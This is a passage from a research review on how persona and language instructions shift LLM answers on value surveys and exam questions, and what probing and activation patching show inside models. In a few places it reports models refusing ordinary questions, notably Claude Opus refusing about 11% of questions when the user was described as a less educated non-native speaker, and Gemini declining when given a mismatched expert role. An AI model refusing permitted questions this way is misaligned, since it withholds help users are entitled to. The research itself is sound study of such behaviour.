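Language and persona were about equally effective in this experiment, but naming the country worked much better in a study with more countries. In that study, *LLMs and Cultural Values*, Rigouts Terryn and Bulté (2026) asked ten models 63 questions from the two surveys, covering 11 countries and their main languages. The 2025 preprint gives average correlations between the models' answers and people's. A high correlation means that a model and people give high ratings for the same countries.

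| Prompt | Hofstede scores | World Values Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Local language, "from the perspective of a human" | 0.10 | 0.23 |
| Local language, naming the nationality | 0.28 | 0.38 |
| English, naming the nationality | 0.53 | 0.44 |

When questions were in the local language, telling a model to answer as someone of that nationality (as a Turk for questions in Turkish, for example) brought its answers closer to those of people of that nationality. On average, keeping the stated nationality but asking in another language brought them closer still. This ranking was similar across models, though all of them date from 2024 or earlier.

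The prompt includes the phrase "from the perspective of a human" because GPT-4 answered inconsistently when no perspective was given. When asked how important leisure is, it sometimes said "very important" and sometimes "not at all", explaining, "As an artificial intelligence, I don't require leisure time". A no-persona control is therefore less neutral for questions about values than for questions about the shape of a made-up word. The model may answer as a person in one reply and as a machine in the next, and a persona can change the results just by preventing that switch.

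### The language of the persona and the language of the question

The persona instruction and the question can be in different languages, so "the language of the prompt" can mean the language of either. *Calibrated to Whom?* (Asseri and Asseri, 2026) separates the two in an experiment with JEV, a model that TypeSafe AI released in September 2026. Given a description of a situation and a question with fixed options, JEV returns a probability for each option rather than writing text. TypeSafe trained it mainly on English and intends it as a cheap component for making decisions inside other software.

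Asseri and Asseri had JEV answer Hofstede's 24 questions as 12 Saudi and 12 American personas, matched on age and gender where the description gave them. They measured how much JEV's answers changed when the persona switched from American to Saudi. The table shows this change as a percentage of the difference between the two countries' published scores, counting only changes in the same direction as that difference.

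| Language of the persona instruction | English questions | Arabic questions |
|---|---|---|
| English | 103.5 | 71.6 |
| Arabic | 97.2 | 70.2 |

Putting the questions in Arabic reduced the movement by 29.5 points on average. Putting the persona in Arabic reduced it by only 3.9, and may have had no effect, since the uncertainty range runs from a reduction of 8.9 to an increase of 1.5. The largest reductions were on particular questions, such as whether people should never break an organisation's rules. In English, Saudi personas agreed with this more strongly than American ones, by about half a point on a five-point scale, but in Arabic the difference nearly vanished. Asseri and Asseri used only one Arabic translation, so the cause could be its wording rather than Arabic itself.

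This is somewhat reassuring about Yuan and colleagues' experiment, which changed the language of the system prompt between conditions but not the language of the question. If other models resemble JEV, that confound matters much less than Won and Hu's results suggested, because Won and Hu changed the language of the question. However, JEV is an unusual model, and opinions about rules and bosses are very different from judgments about *niao*.

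Prompting in Arabic also did not have the same effect as stating a Saudi identity. Without a persona, switching from English to Arabic moved JEV's scores in the Saudi direction about as often as chance would. They moved that way on only one of the six dimensions in the main version of the experiment, and on three or four in the others.

### Moving an answer and moving it towards people

An instruction can change a model's answers considerably without making them more like people's answers. In *LLMs and Cultural Values*, answers to Hofstede's questions varied more from country to country when only the language changed than when an English prompt named the nationality (the standard deviation divided by the mean was 0.21 against 0.15). But the correlation with people's answers was 0.10 for language and 0.53 for nationality. Measuring only variation would have made language look like the stronger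 influence.

In *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026) measured the effects of language and stated identity separately. They gave four models 101 questions from the World Values Survey in seven languages, covering 13 combinations of language and country. One version of the prompt changed only the language. The others were also in the local language but added, for Mexico, "I am from Mexico", "Answer as if you are from Mexico", or "How do you think someone from Mexico would answer?"

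In each table cell, the first figure is how far the answers moved from the model's plain English answers, on a scale from 0 to 1. The second is how much closer they came to real respondents' answers, with a minus sign if they moved away.

| Model | Language only | Country of the user | Country of the persona | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.137, −0.005 | 0.166, 0.007 | 0.193, 0.031 | 0.261, 0.073 |
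| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.105, −0.010 | 0.150, 0.018 | 0.192, 0.019 | 0.209, 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.128, 0.012 | 0.168, 0.038 | 0.216, 0.059 | 0.238, 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.128, −0.034 | 0.169, −0.007 | 0.216, 0.020 | 0.255, 0.034 |

Switching the prompt's language changed every model's answers, but on average it moved three of the four slightly further from the answers of people who speak that language. Adding a persona moved all four closer to those speakers' answers, though most of the movement didn't reduce the distance. GPT-5.4's answers started 0.344 away, moved 0.193 and ended up only 0.031 closer, so the persona closed about 9% of the gap. It closed about 16% for Gemini and 6% for Claude and Qwen.

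No model could have closed the whole gap, because each gave a single answer and Wedgwood and colleagues compared it with the spread of answers in a population. If 62% of a country's respondents answer "yes" to a yes-or-no question, a model that also answers "yes" is still 0.38 away. The percentages therefore understate how well the persona worked, but they don't change the order of the four prompts.

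JEV's results had a similar problem. Suppose a map shows the published difference between Saudi Arabia and the United States as a town 100 kilometres due north. In the main English version of the experiment, the persona moved JEV's answers 87 kilometres north but also 61 kilometres sideways, leaving them 62 kilometres from the town. In Arabic, the answers moved only 62 kilometres north but less far sideways, and ended up 60 kilometres from the town. English was much better when measured by distance north, but the two languages hardly differed in distance from the town. Much of the sideways movement came from long-term orientation, a preference for planning and thrift over tradition and national pride. Saudi personas scored 33 points lower on this than American ones, while Saudi Arabia's published score is 10 points higher than the American one.

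A close match with real people can also be misleading if the model would have matched them without the persona. Rigouts Terryn and Bulté found that, whatever the prompt, models' answers most resemble those of people in the Netherlands, Germany, the United States and Japan. When the prompt was in English and named no country, the answers correlated 0.81 with Dutch respondents' across questions. Asking in Dutch raised the correlation to 0.84, and also naming the nationality raised it to 0.88. A researcher who tested only the last prompt might attribute the close match to the persona, although the correlation was already high without it.

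The models were much worse at matching Indians' answers. When an English prompt told them to answer as an Indian person, their answers correlated 0.20 with those of Indians and 0.67 with those of Germans. Asking in Hindi without naming a nationality gave almost the same correlations (0.25 and 0.67).

It is hard to say whether the answers to Jeripity Venkata's dilemmas moved closer to people's answers at all, because the survey benchmark looks wrong. The paper reports that the models' advice was on average 0.76 points more individualist than survey answers would predict, with Japan as the only exception. The benchmark uses question 71 of the World Values Survey to measure attitudes to authority and question 75 to measure attitudes to gender roles, but Wedgwood and colleagues, using the same wave of the survey, list both under trust in institutions. The benchmark also uses question 45 to measure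 attitudes to divorce, while they list it under traditional authority. These problems don't affect the comparisons between English and local-language prompts, which don't depend on the benchmark.

### Playing a person and predicting one

Asking a model to predict how someone from a country would answer often worked better than asking it to be that person. In Wedgwood and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5.4 improved on its plain English answers by 0.073 when predicting, compared with 0.031 when given the persona. Prediction worked better than the persona in all 13 combinations of language and country for GPT-5.4 and Gemini, and in 11 for Qwen. For Claude, it worked better in only seven, and the two methods had equal averages.

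The comparison has some flaws. Gemini gave a usable answer to 86.1% of the questions as a persona but only 79.0% as a forecaster, so its two scores come from somewhat different sets of questions. Every prompt also ended by telling the model, if unsure, to choose the option that best matched "your view". That instruction is odd for a forecaster and may have made the forecasts worse.

Wedgwood and colleagues suggest that the two prompts set different tasks, since a persona still answers in the first person. Developers train the Assistant to express certain attitudes, and these plausibly carry over into the roles it plays, though the researchers didn't test this. A model might hesitate to call homosexuality unjustifiable even in character, but readily predict that most people in some country would say so. Forecasting helped most on religion, where people in many countries hold views far from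 the Assistant's usual ones. It helped least on trust in institutions and on democracy, and barely helped for Britain, Canada and the United States, where the models' default answers were already fairly close to people's views.

JEV's results give this pattern some support. Asseri and Asseri tested a prompt that described the respondent in the third person and asked which answer that person would choose. In English, this prompt moved answers in the Saudi direction by 89% of the published difference, compared with 104% for "Imagine you are...", but it reduced the overall error from 68% to 58%. In Arabic, the error fell only from 74% to 71%.

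Forecasts are still not a good substitute for a survey. Eriksson and colleagues asked their models for forecasts, and these underestimated the differences between societies by more than half. For a typical everyday situation, the correlation between the forecasts and real ratings across 90 societies was only 0.23 to 0.33, depending on the model. The models predicted attitudes to kissing and flirting much better than attitudes to talking or reading a newspaper, perhaps because people write more about cultural differences in kissing and flirting.

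Which prompt to use depends on the purpose. Researchers who want a rough idea of what Dutch people think should probably ask the model to predict their answers, but those studying how it behaves in the role of a Dutch speaker have to give it that role. A model acting as a language tutor or game character also has to speak in the first person, even if it might be better at describing such a person from outside.

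### Speaking Spanish in Madrid and in Guadalajara

Nationality and native language are different identities, so "you are from Mexico" and "you are a native speaker of Spanish" describe different, though overlapping, groups of people. Native Spanish speakers from Madrid and from Guadalajara, Mexico, are citizens of countries with different histories and politics. A Mexican whose first language is Nahuatl is not a native speaker of Spanish.

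The value surveys are organised by country, so they offer no obvious target for a model told only that it is a native speaker of Spanish. Wedgwood and colleagues treat Argentina, Colombia and Mexico as three separate targets, all with questions in Spanish. Such a model could imitate one of these countries, or Spain, or some average of them all. If its answers moved towards Mexico's and away from Spain's, it would be hard to say whether the instruction had worked.

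In Jeripity Venkata's tests, saying that the user was from Mexico seems to have changed a model's advice more than writing in Spanish did. The average individualism score was 4.23 for the plain English dilemmas and 4.05 for the Spanish ones. Adding "I am from Mexico" lowered the average to 3.50 in English and 3.52 in Spanish. Each average is based on only 30 answers.

Other languages are also shared by countries with different values. Rystrøm and colleagues used language as a stand-in for culture, on the grounds that users rarely state their nationality, and chose Portuguese because Portugal and Brazil have distinct patterns of values. Eriksson and colleagues had an especially clear comparison in Arabic, because people in Algeria and Saudi Arabia had answered the same Arabic questionnaire. None of their four models reproduced the difference between the two countries, in English or in Arabic,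 even though the prompt named the country. A prompt that said only "native speaker of Arabic" would have given the models even less information.

For a language spoken mainly in one country, such as Bulgarian, the "native speaker" label comes closer to naming that country. "Native speaker of Dutch" fairly strongly suggests the Netherlands, but the models' default answers are already so similar to Dutch people's that a value survey would be a poor test of whether a Dutch persona had any effect. Turkish would be a better choice, since most of its speakers live in Turkey and the models' default answers differ greatly from those of Turkish respondents.

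A bare language label also leaves out traits, such as age, that may matter as much as country. In JEV's answers, old Saudi personas scored 57.6 points lower on individualism than young ones. The gap between Saudi and American personas was 73.6 points in English and 54.1 in Arabic. If a prompt says only that the model is a native speaker, the experimenter doesn't know what age, if any, the answers reflect.

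The prompts in these studies, like Manev's country persona, described where someone comes from. None told a model that it was a native speaker, how many languages it spoke, or that there was a language it didn't speak. The studies can show that a short statement of identity changes answers about values while the language stays the same, as it did in Haslett and colleagues' 20 models. Since naming Turkey doesn't bring a model's answers close to those of real Turks, a vaguer statement such as "you are a native speaker of Turkish" is unlikely to do so.

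These studies don't show whether a monolingual persona would answer differently from a bilingual one, because a nationality doesn't specify how many languages a person speaks. Researchers also can't use the results to predict how a persona will react to the sound of a word, because such reactions have little to do with opinions on divorce. They could partly address these limits with little extra work by adding "You are a native Spanish speaker" to Wedgwood and colleagues' set of prompts, in both English and Spanish, and comparing the answers with those of respondents in Spain and Mexico.

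## Do role instructions make answers more or less accurate?

Role instructions usually have only a small effect on average accuracy, and whether they raise or lower it depends on the model and the role. Many individual answers can change even when the average barely does. Questions with a right answer show whether a persona also changes answers that shouldn't depend on it. For example, a Turkish persona should answer a survey question about divorce differently from a Dutch one, but both should give the same charge for an electron.

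### No role beat having no role

Guides for developers have long suggested roles such as "You are a world-class Python developer", on the theory that the model will then answer as an expert would. Zheng, Pei and colleagues tested this in *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful*, first posted in 2023 and published in 2024. They used 162 roles, of which 112 were occupations and the rest were relationships such as mother or friend. Nine open-weight models answered 2,410 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a standard collection of exam questions on subjects from law to physics.

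No role made answers significantly more accurate than asking the question alone, and some made them less accurate. Roles that matched the subject, such as a lawyer for law questions, raised accuracy by only about 0.4 percentage points over mismatched roles.

Zheng and colleagues also looked for the best role for each question. Using the correct answers to pick it raised accuracy significantly, which they take as a sign that some persona can lead the model to the right answer. But with 162 roles to try, one could easily succeed by chance. If each role independently had a 2% chance of producing the right answer to a question, at least one would succeed 96% of the time. Automatic methods that chose a role without seeing the answer mostly did little better than choosing at random. The researchers concluded that the effect of a persona may be largely random.

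### What a persona ought to do

Whether a change in accuracy is a fault depends on the persona. In *Principled Personas*, Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) therefore set three requirements before testing any models. A model told it is an expert in the subject should do at least as well as one with no persona. Irrelevant details, such as a name or a favourite colour, should make no difference. Relevant attributes should affect the scores, so a persona with a graduate education should do better than one who only finished primary school. They then tested nine open-weight models on 27 tasks covering facts, reasoning and mathematics.

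Expert personas did no worse than the same model without a persona on 78% to 100% of the tasks, depending on the model and the kind of expert. The clearest gains came from personas that another model had tailored to each question, such as an expert in Minoan civilization. But such a persona also contains a hint about the question's topic, so the gain may come from the hint rather than the role.

The models often failed the second requirement. With the lowest-scoring name or colour, their scores differed significantly from their scores without a persona on 14% to 59% of tasks. The scores were usually lower, and the largest drops were almost 30 points. These percentages probably overstate the problem, because they reflect only the worst of 12 names or six colours. Unless the significance test corrects for that selection, chance alone could produce a "significant" drop on up to about a quarter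 of tasks for names and a seventh for colours. But Luz de Araujo and colleagues still found a significant drop when they averaged over all the names and colours. Telling the models that irrelevant attributes should not affect their answers helped only the largest ones, with 70 billion parameters or more.

Relevant attributes of the role had a small effect. Each step up in education raised scores by 0.7 points on average, and each step towards a narrower specialism raised them by 0.8.

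### Experts, laypeople and toddlers

The Wharton School's tests used harder questions and many more repetitions. *Playing Pretend* (Basil, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025) tested six commercial models, including GPT-4o, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on 198 PhD-level science questions and 300 questions on engineering, law and chemistry. Each model answered every question 25 times under each prompt, so each model gave 4,950 answers per prompt on the science questions.

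On the science questions, no expert role reliably helped any model. The only significant gain was for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which scored 9.8 points higher when told to act as a young child who "sometimes mixes things up". With dozens of comparisons, this could easily be luck. On the other set, no expert role significantly helped five of the six models, and Basil and colleagues counted nine significant losses. All five expert roles helped the sixth model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, with the engineer role adding 8.9 points (95% range 3.3 to 14.8).

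Roles with little knowledge often lowered accuracy, as they should if the model plays them well. The toddler role lowered accuracy in four of the six models, according to Knowledge at Wharton, the school's magazine.

The experiment may slightly understate how much a role can help, because its standard system prompt already called the model "a very intelligent assistant". Lennart Meincke, one of the researchers, told the magazine that people expected personas to help a lot when language models first came out, "but it matters less today". Zheng and colleagues' results suggest that roles didn't improve factual accuracy much in earlier models either.

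Results from 2026 disagree on whether personas raise or lower accuracy. In *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026) found that accuracy on MMLU fell from 71.6% without a persona to 68.0% with a minimal expert description and 66.3% with a long one. In one of their examples, a model correctly calculated the chance of rolling at least 3 with two dice, but got it wrong when told to act as a mathematics expert. They suggest that a persona puts the model into an instruction-following mode at the expense of recalling facts. This is a guess, but it would explain why longer descriptions reduced accuracy more.

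The same personas raised scores on open-ended science questions by 0.60 points on a ten-point scale, as graded by another model. Hu and colleagues attribute the gain to a more structured format rather than new knowledge. *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (2026) similarly reports small differences overall but substantial changes in how the models wrote, across 38 expert roles and 1,140 questions.

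The most recent comparison, *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2026), uses requests from real conversations in which users had assigned the model a role, along with a second version of each request with the role removed. With the role, the accuracy of claims about the subject rose by 0.5 to 9.1 points in seven of eight models, including 4.5 points for GPT-5.4, but fell by 4.6 points in the eighth, Claude Sonnet 4.6. A judge model scored the answers against a checklist, so these figures are less certain than scores from an answer key. Still, the results don't suggest that newer models have stopped reacting to roles.

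### Losing marks without losing knowledge

A role can lower a model's score even when the model knows the answer. When Basil and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Flash the role of an expert in the wrong field, it declined to answer in 10.56 of 25 attempts on average, typically saying it lacked the expertise. The role led the model not to use its knowledge of physics, though that knowledge was still there.

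Roles also make models worse at following rules about format. Ji and colleagues attached requirements that a program can check, such as a word limit or a fixed closing phrase, to both versions of each task. Compliance fell by 17 to 30 points in every model when the request included a role. That is much larger than any of the average changes in accuracy above. It is also a problem for designs with strict scoring, like Yuan and colleagues'. If a language identity makes a model follow the format less reliably in the same way, the model will score below a no-persona control even if its judgments are identical.

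Reusens and colleagues labelled users as native or non-native speakers of English, and their results show how large such losses can be. The table gives the accuracy reported in their 2024 preprint for questions with an objectively right answer. The first figure in each cell is for prompts by native speakers, and the second is for prompts by non-native speakers.

| Model | No label (%) | Correct label (%) | Swapped label (%) |
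|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 82, 81 | 84, 81 | 83, 83 |
| GPT-4o | 94, 93 | 94, 93 | 94, 93 |
| Claude Haiku | 87, 86 | 87, 84 | 85, 86 |
| Claude Sonnet | 87, 87 | 88, 63 | 63, 87 |
| Qwen1.5 7B | 83, 82 | 83, 82 | 83, 83 |

Sonnet's score fell 24 points whenever the label said "non-native", regardless of who had written the prompt. The drop reflected a change in how it replied more than a loss of ability. Reusens and colleagues found that it answered several questions in other languages, including Spanish, French and Indonesian, although the system prompt named none of them. Haiku began explaining the options instead of choosing one, and GPT-3.5 sometimes repeated the instructions. Labels had little effect on the review and writing tasks, and hardly any on GPT-4o. All these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the table is better evidence of what can go wrong than of what current models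 do.

The preprint also includes a version with no label, in which the model first had to guess whether the writer was a native speaker. Sonnet's accuracy fell by about 25 points for both groups, to 63% for native writers and 62% for non-native ones, and GPT-4o's fell to 85% and 84%. The gap between the two groups never exceeded 3 points in any model, so the added task reduced accuracy far more than anything the model inferred about the writer. Several models struggled to give a one-word guess, and Qwen often declined to guess.

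Refusals also contributed to the results of the other experiment on user labels. Poole-Dayan and colleagues put a short biography before each question and found that Claude Opus refused almost 11% of questions when the biography described a less educated non-native speaker, compared with 3.6% with no biography. The user's actual wording matters too. In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) compared responses from 34 open-weight models to more and less fluent versions of English prompts, and found substantially lower quality for the least fluent.

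More recent models can still give too much weight to a prompt's description of someone else as an expert. In *When Expert Disagreement Hurts* (2026), GPT-5.6 Terra abandoned its answer 6.8 points more often when the prompt called a disagreeing adviser an expert, and expert disagreement lowered its accuracy by 8.8 points. Claude Opus 4.8 rarely changed its answer.

### The same score from different answers

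Suppose a model answers 100 questions without a persona and gets 70 right. With a persona, it gets 12 of those 70 wrong but correctly answers 12 that it had missed before.

| | Right with persona | Wrong with persona | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right without persona | 58 | 12 | 70 |
| Wrong without persona | 12 | 18 | 30 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

The model scores 70% with and without the persona, although 24 answers switch between right and wrong. More may have changed, since the model could have given a different wrong answer to some of the 18 questions it got wrong both times. A researcher who compares only the total scores will miss these changes and conclude that the persona had no effect.

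This happens in practice when the language of the question changes. In *Evaluating Large Language Models on Iranian Doctoral Entrance Exams* (2026), GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 433 questions in both Persian and English. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the two languages, because a model got about as many questions right only in Persian as only in English.

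Some answers change even when the persona stays the same. In *Persona Non Grata*, Guerra-Solano and Li (2026) kept each of 41 personas fixed while varying the wording of the prompt and the temperature in 48 combinations. For Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy differed by only about one point between two typical combinations. But of the questions the model answered correctly at least once with a given persona, it answered only 42% correctly in all 48 combinations. This is a strict standard, because one wrong answer in 48 is enough to fail it, but it shows that average accuracy can stay nearly the same while individual answers change.

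To show an effect, a persona therefore has to change more answers than repeating the same prompt would. Basil and colleagues ran repeated trials, which make this comparison possible, and report that prompts can dramatically change performance on particular questions. But results from 25 trials are still noisy. If a model has an even chance of answering a question correctly, two batches of 25 with the same prompt will differ by at least seven correct answers about one time in 15. Among hundreds of questions, a few large differences will almost certainly appear by chance.

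A psycholinguist who treats each answer as a Dutch speaker's judgment needs to know which answers changed, even if the gains and losses in accuracy cancel out and wouldn't matter to someone who only wants correct answers. If a model with a Dutch persona gets more questions right about Dutch history and fewer right about Korean history, the Dutch identity is probably affecting its answers, even when the total score stays the same. If the gains and losses are scattered across subjects and change when the experimenter rewords the persona, they are more likely to be noise.

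### A native language in physics and in grammar

A native language is as irrelevant to a physics question as a name or a favourite colour. A model should give the same charge for the electron whether it is told to be a Dutch speaker or a Korean speaker, and a gap between the two personas' scores would be a fault in the model. The names in *Principled Personas*, which include Yumi, Muhammad and Gustavo, already suggest a linguistic background, so a native-speaker label might well lower accuracy somewhat too.

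Telling a model that it speaks no other language can make its persona relevant to the physics question if the question is in a language the persona doesn't speak. Gemini refused to answer some questions when playing the wrong expert, which suggests that some models would take this limit seriously. The persona would then seem to have made the model worse at physics.

Grammar is different because native speakers are the authority on it. Linguists study how a language works using acceptability judgments, which *QFrCoLA* (2025) describes as distinguishing correct, natural sentences from unacceptable ones. For judging a Dutch sentence, being a native Dutch speaker is a relevant attribute, much closer to expertise than to a favourite colour. A model told it is a native Dutch speaker should judge Dutch sentences at least as well as a model given no persona, and better than one told it started learning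 Dutch last year. It might reasonably do worse on some English sentences. For example, a Dutch beginner in English might accept "Yesterday went I to the market", which follows Dutch word order.

The identity could also help. According to *Explain-then-Process* (2025), models asked for such judgments typically start by paraphrasing or translating the sentences, and often lose the grammatical detail that matters. For example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet compared the correct sentence "Only a popsicle that Danielle admires ever freezes" with an incorrect one. It reduced both to paraphrases, lost track of what permits the word "ever", and accepted the incorrect sentence. A Dutch persona might prevent some of these errors if it stopped a model from translating Dutch sentences into English before judging them, but not if it only made the model's explanations sound more Dutch.

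Any such gain may be hard to detect. In *Principled Personas*, relevant attributes added less than a point per step. If a Dutch persona changed some of a model's judgments from wrong to right and others from right to wrong, affecting 10% in total for a net gain of one point, an experimenter would need nearly 8,000 sentences for an 80% chance of detecting the gain at the usual significance threshold.

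## What changes inside a model when it is given a role?

Researchers can't tell from a model's answers alone what it drew on to produce them. With an open-weight model, they can also examine the numbers it computes along the way and change some of them to see what happens. Such experiments show that role instructions have traceable effects inside models. They provide much less evidence about whether telling a model it speaks one language puts it in a different internal state from telling it that it speaks two.

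### Activations, probes and patching

A language model turns each token into a list of numbers and revises the list in a series of layers. Llama-3.3-70B has 80 layers, and each token's list has 8,192 numbers. A layer has two main parts: attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token's numbers separately. After the last layer, the numbers at the final token determine how probable each possible next token is. The intermediate numbers are called activations. They are unlabeled, so nobody can tell just by looking which ones relate to Dutch. Layers don't have fixed functions either, and a result about layer 20 of one model may not hold for layer 20 of another.

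A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict some property of the text from the activations. To test whether a layer contains information about valence, they might record its activations for several hundred words, train the probe on most of them with the labels "positive" and "negative", and test it on the rest. A high score shows that the layer contains the information, but not that the model uses it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such methods, points out that later layers may never use what a probe can decode. A probe may also succeed by detecting something correlated with the property. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) gives the example of a probe that seems to detect grammatical categories but may be detecting individual words.

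Activation patching tests which of a model's internal activations it uses to produce an answer. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains the method with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The researcher runs the Louvre prompt and saves the activations, then runs the Colosseum prompt but overwrites some of its activations with the saved ones. If this makes the model more likely to answer "Paris", the overwritten part carries information about the landmark.

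Patching's main limit is that it traces only the difference between the two prompts. The parts of the model that make the answer a city behave the same way for both landmarks, so swapping their activations has no effect. If the second prompt were the Italian for "The Colosseum is in", patching would trace the language instead of the landmark. If the prompts differed in both persona and language, it would trace a mixture of the two.

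### Decoding the shape of a word

Yuan and colleagues used probes to check whether the shifts in Llama's answers reflected changes inside the model. They recorded its activations about every ten layers, trained the probes on 80% of the words and tested them on the rest.

In the shape task, the probe for the English persona was right 59% of the time at layer 1 and 99% at layer 10. The probes for the Dutch and Mandarin monolinguals improved slightly more slowly, and those for the bilinguals more slowly still. At layer 20, accuracy was 97% for the Mandarin monolingual and 84% for the Chinese-English bilingual. By layers 70 to 80, all the probes were nearly perfect. Yuan and colleagues suggest that a bilingual identity causes interference, which delays the model's representation of sound.

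The near-perfect scores show that the late layers contained enough information to sort almost every word correctly, yet Llama's answers under both bilingual prompts matched the labels only about as often as guessing would. Barez and colleagues warn about this gap between what can be decoded from a model and what the model uses.

The probes may have decoded spelling rather than shape. Each of Alper and Averbuch-Elor's words uses letters from only the sharp or only the round class, and every syllable begins with a consonant, so a word's first letter determines its label. A probe could therefore score 100% from information about spelling alone, even if the model did not associate the sound of *bodubo* with roundness.

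Each syllable begins 18 words on the list. If Yuan and colleagues split the words at random, about 14 of those 18 would usually be in the training set, and the probe would only have to memorize which syllables went with which label. Keeping some letters out of the training set entirely would be a harder test.

Barez and colleagues recommend a control task, which means training the same probe on arbitrary labels. Here the words could be relabelled by first letter, with *p, k, s, b, m* and *l* arbitrarily grouped on one side. If the probe learned that division equally well, its accuracy would be evidence of spelling, not of sound symbolism. Yuan and colleagues report no such control. They also describe the information as "linearly decodable", meaning that a weighted sum of the activations would reveal it, but their probe was a small neural network, which can find more complicated patterns.

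The gap between 97% and 84% still needs an explanation. It amounts to roughly 17 of the 130 or so test words, which is more than the choice of test words would usually produce. But Yuan and colleagues report only one split of the words and don't say how much the result changes when they retrain the probe.

The language of the instructions explains the lag at least as well as the persona does, since only the bilingual's prompt mixed English with Chinese. According to the research summarised in *Target-Language Generation in Multilingual Models* (2026), the effects of input language are clearest in a model's early layers, and those of output language in its late layers. The lag appeared in the early layers and disappeared later, which is consistent with mixed input as the cause. Qwen received the same prompts but showed no clear lag, so telling a model that it is bilingual does not always produce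 one.

### The valence of words the persona can't read

Llama's valence results differed much more between personas. The probe for the English persona scored 48% at layer 1, rose to 91% at layer 10 and stayed above 99% from layer 30. The probe for the Mandarin monolingual reached about 90% in the deeper layers, while the one for the Dutch monolingual levelled off at 74% and fell to 59% at the last layer. The probes for the bilingual versions peaked at 92% for Chinese and 78% for Dutch.

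Yuan and colleagues conclude that a Chinese identity evokes stronger representations of valence than a Dutch one, perhaps because emotional associations transfer better from English to Chinese. But the language of the items changed along with the persona, so Llama may have processed the Dutch words better than the toneless pinyin. Qwen's training included plenty of Chinese, yet its gap was similar, with above 85% for Chinese and below 75% for Dutch, which suggests that the pinyin was the problem.

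Probes can test whether Llama still had access to the meaning of the Dutch words, because they detect what information is present in the model. Under the Mandarin-only prompt, their accuracy was about 90%, far above what the sound of the words would allow. This suggests that Llama had worked out what many of the words meant, even though the prompt denied it any knowledge of Dutch.

The evidence of the same thing is weaker for the Dutch monolingual. Its answers matched only 56% of the labels for Chinese words, but the probe reached 74%. Llama may have processed the meaning of some of the pinyin without this affecting its answers. The comparison is rough, because the probe was scored on fewer words and at the layers where it did best.

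A low probe score doesn't prove that the model lacks the information, either. When Qwen was given the role of a Dutch-English bilingual, the probe was right only 54% of the time at the deepest layer, but Qwen's answers matched 67.5% of the labels, so Qwen must have had some information that this probe missed.

### Following one word through a model

Poonia and Jain (2025), in *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching*, traced how an identity in the prompt affects the answer, which none of Yuan and colleagues' probes show. They tested identities such as "Asian student", "good student" and "bad student" on exam questions from MMLU, mainly using Llama 3.2 1B, a small model with 16 layers. The prompts for any two identities differed by one token, so the language and length stayed the same.

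The identities barely changed the average result. The model gave the right answer a probability only 0.0027 lower when it played students with negative descriptions than when it played students with positive ones. To find effects they could trace, Poonia and Jain took pairs of identities and selected the questions that the model got right as one student and wrong as the other. They then copied activations from the correct run into the incorrect run, one layer at a time, and measured how much this favored the right answer over the other three options.

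The MLPs in layers 1 to 3 and the attention in layers 9 to 11 mattered most for all ten pairs of identities. Copying the first MLP's output at the identity word alone worked nearly as well as copying it for the whole prompt. The early MLPs had almost no direct influence on the answer, so their effect must have passed through later layers. Poonia and Jain infer that the early layers turn the identity word into a richer representation, which attention in the middle layers then uses to influence the answer. Pairs with similar meanings, such as "good" and "sharp", produced smaller effects.

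The design partly guarantees the first half of this account, because the prompts differ only in the identity word and any effect has to begin there. The finding about the middle attention layers is more informative, and it has some support in larger models. *Steering at the Source* (2026) added persona directions to different parts of two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. This substantially strengthened the personas' traits only at particular attention layers, mostly layer 20 in Qwen2.5-7B and layer 14 in Llama-3.1-8B.

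Patching one layer at a time can also miss components that affect the answer. If an answer depends on two components together, restoring either one alone may have no effect, as Heimersheim and Nanda show with a simple example. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) derives which interactions single patches cannot detect.

Poonia and Jain didn't test any language identities. Their method would suit a comparison of "Dutch student" and "Korean student" well, since only one word would change. But it traces a very small effect on selected questions, and the model was probably almost evenly split between answers on many of them, so we can't use it to estimate how strongly such an identity would influence a typical answer.

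### The same roles in 31 languages

A role instruction might also affect the model less in some languages than in others. Testing this requires a measure of how far a model has moved from its default behaviour into a role. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) developed one in English in *The Assistant Axis*. They had three models, including Llama-3.3-70B, answer the same questions in 275 roles, such as consultant and ghost, and averaged the activations for each role. The Assistant Axis is the direction in activation space given by the difference between a model's default average and its average over the roles it fully played.

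Lu and colleagues then pushed the activations along this direction. A moderate push away from the Assistant end made the models more willing to take on a role completely, so the direction affects behaviour. They tested roles close to the Assistant, such as lawyer, because models tend to adopt these while still calling themselves language models. "Native speaker of Dutch" could well be such a role, especially when the prompt begins by calling the model a helpful assistant, as Yuan and colleagues' prompts did.

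Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, repeated the procedure in 31 languages with Qwen3-32B. They translated prompts for 30 roles and 50 questions and computed a separate axis for each language. They then compared each axis with the English one using cosine similarity, which is 1 if two directions are the same and 0 if they are at right angles.

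Similarity to the English axis ranged from 0.378 for Swahili to 0.911 for Spanish, with an average of 0.743. Two runs in English had a similarity of 0.969 to each other, and two in Swahili had 0.886, so random variation explains little of the difference. The table groups the languages by their share of Common Crawl, a large public collection of web pages that Yoo and colleagues use as a rough guide to how much training text each language has.

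| Share of web pages | Examples | Average similarity to English | Replies fully in the role (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 1% | Spanish, Dutch, Chinese | 0.846 | 82.4 |
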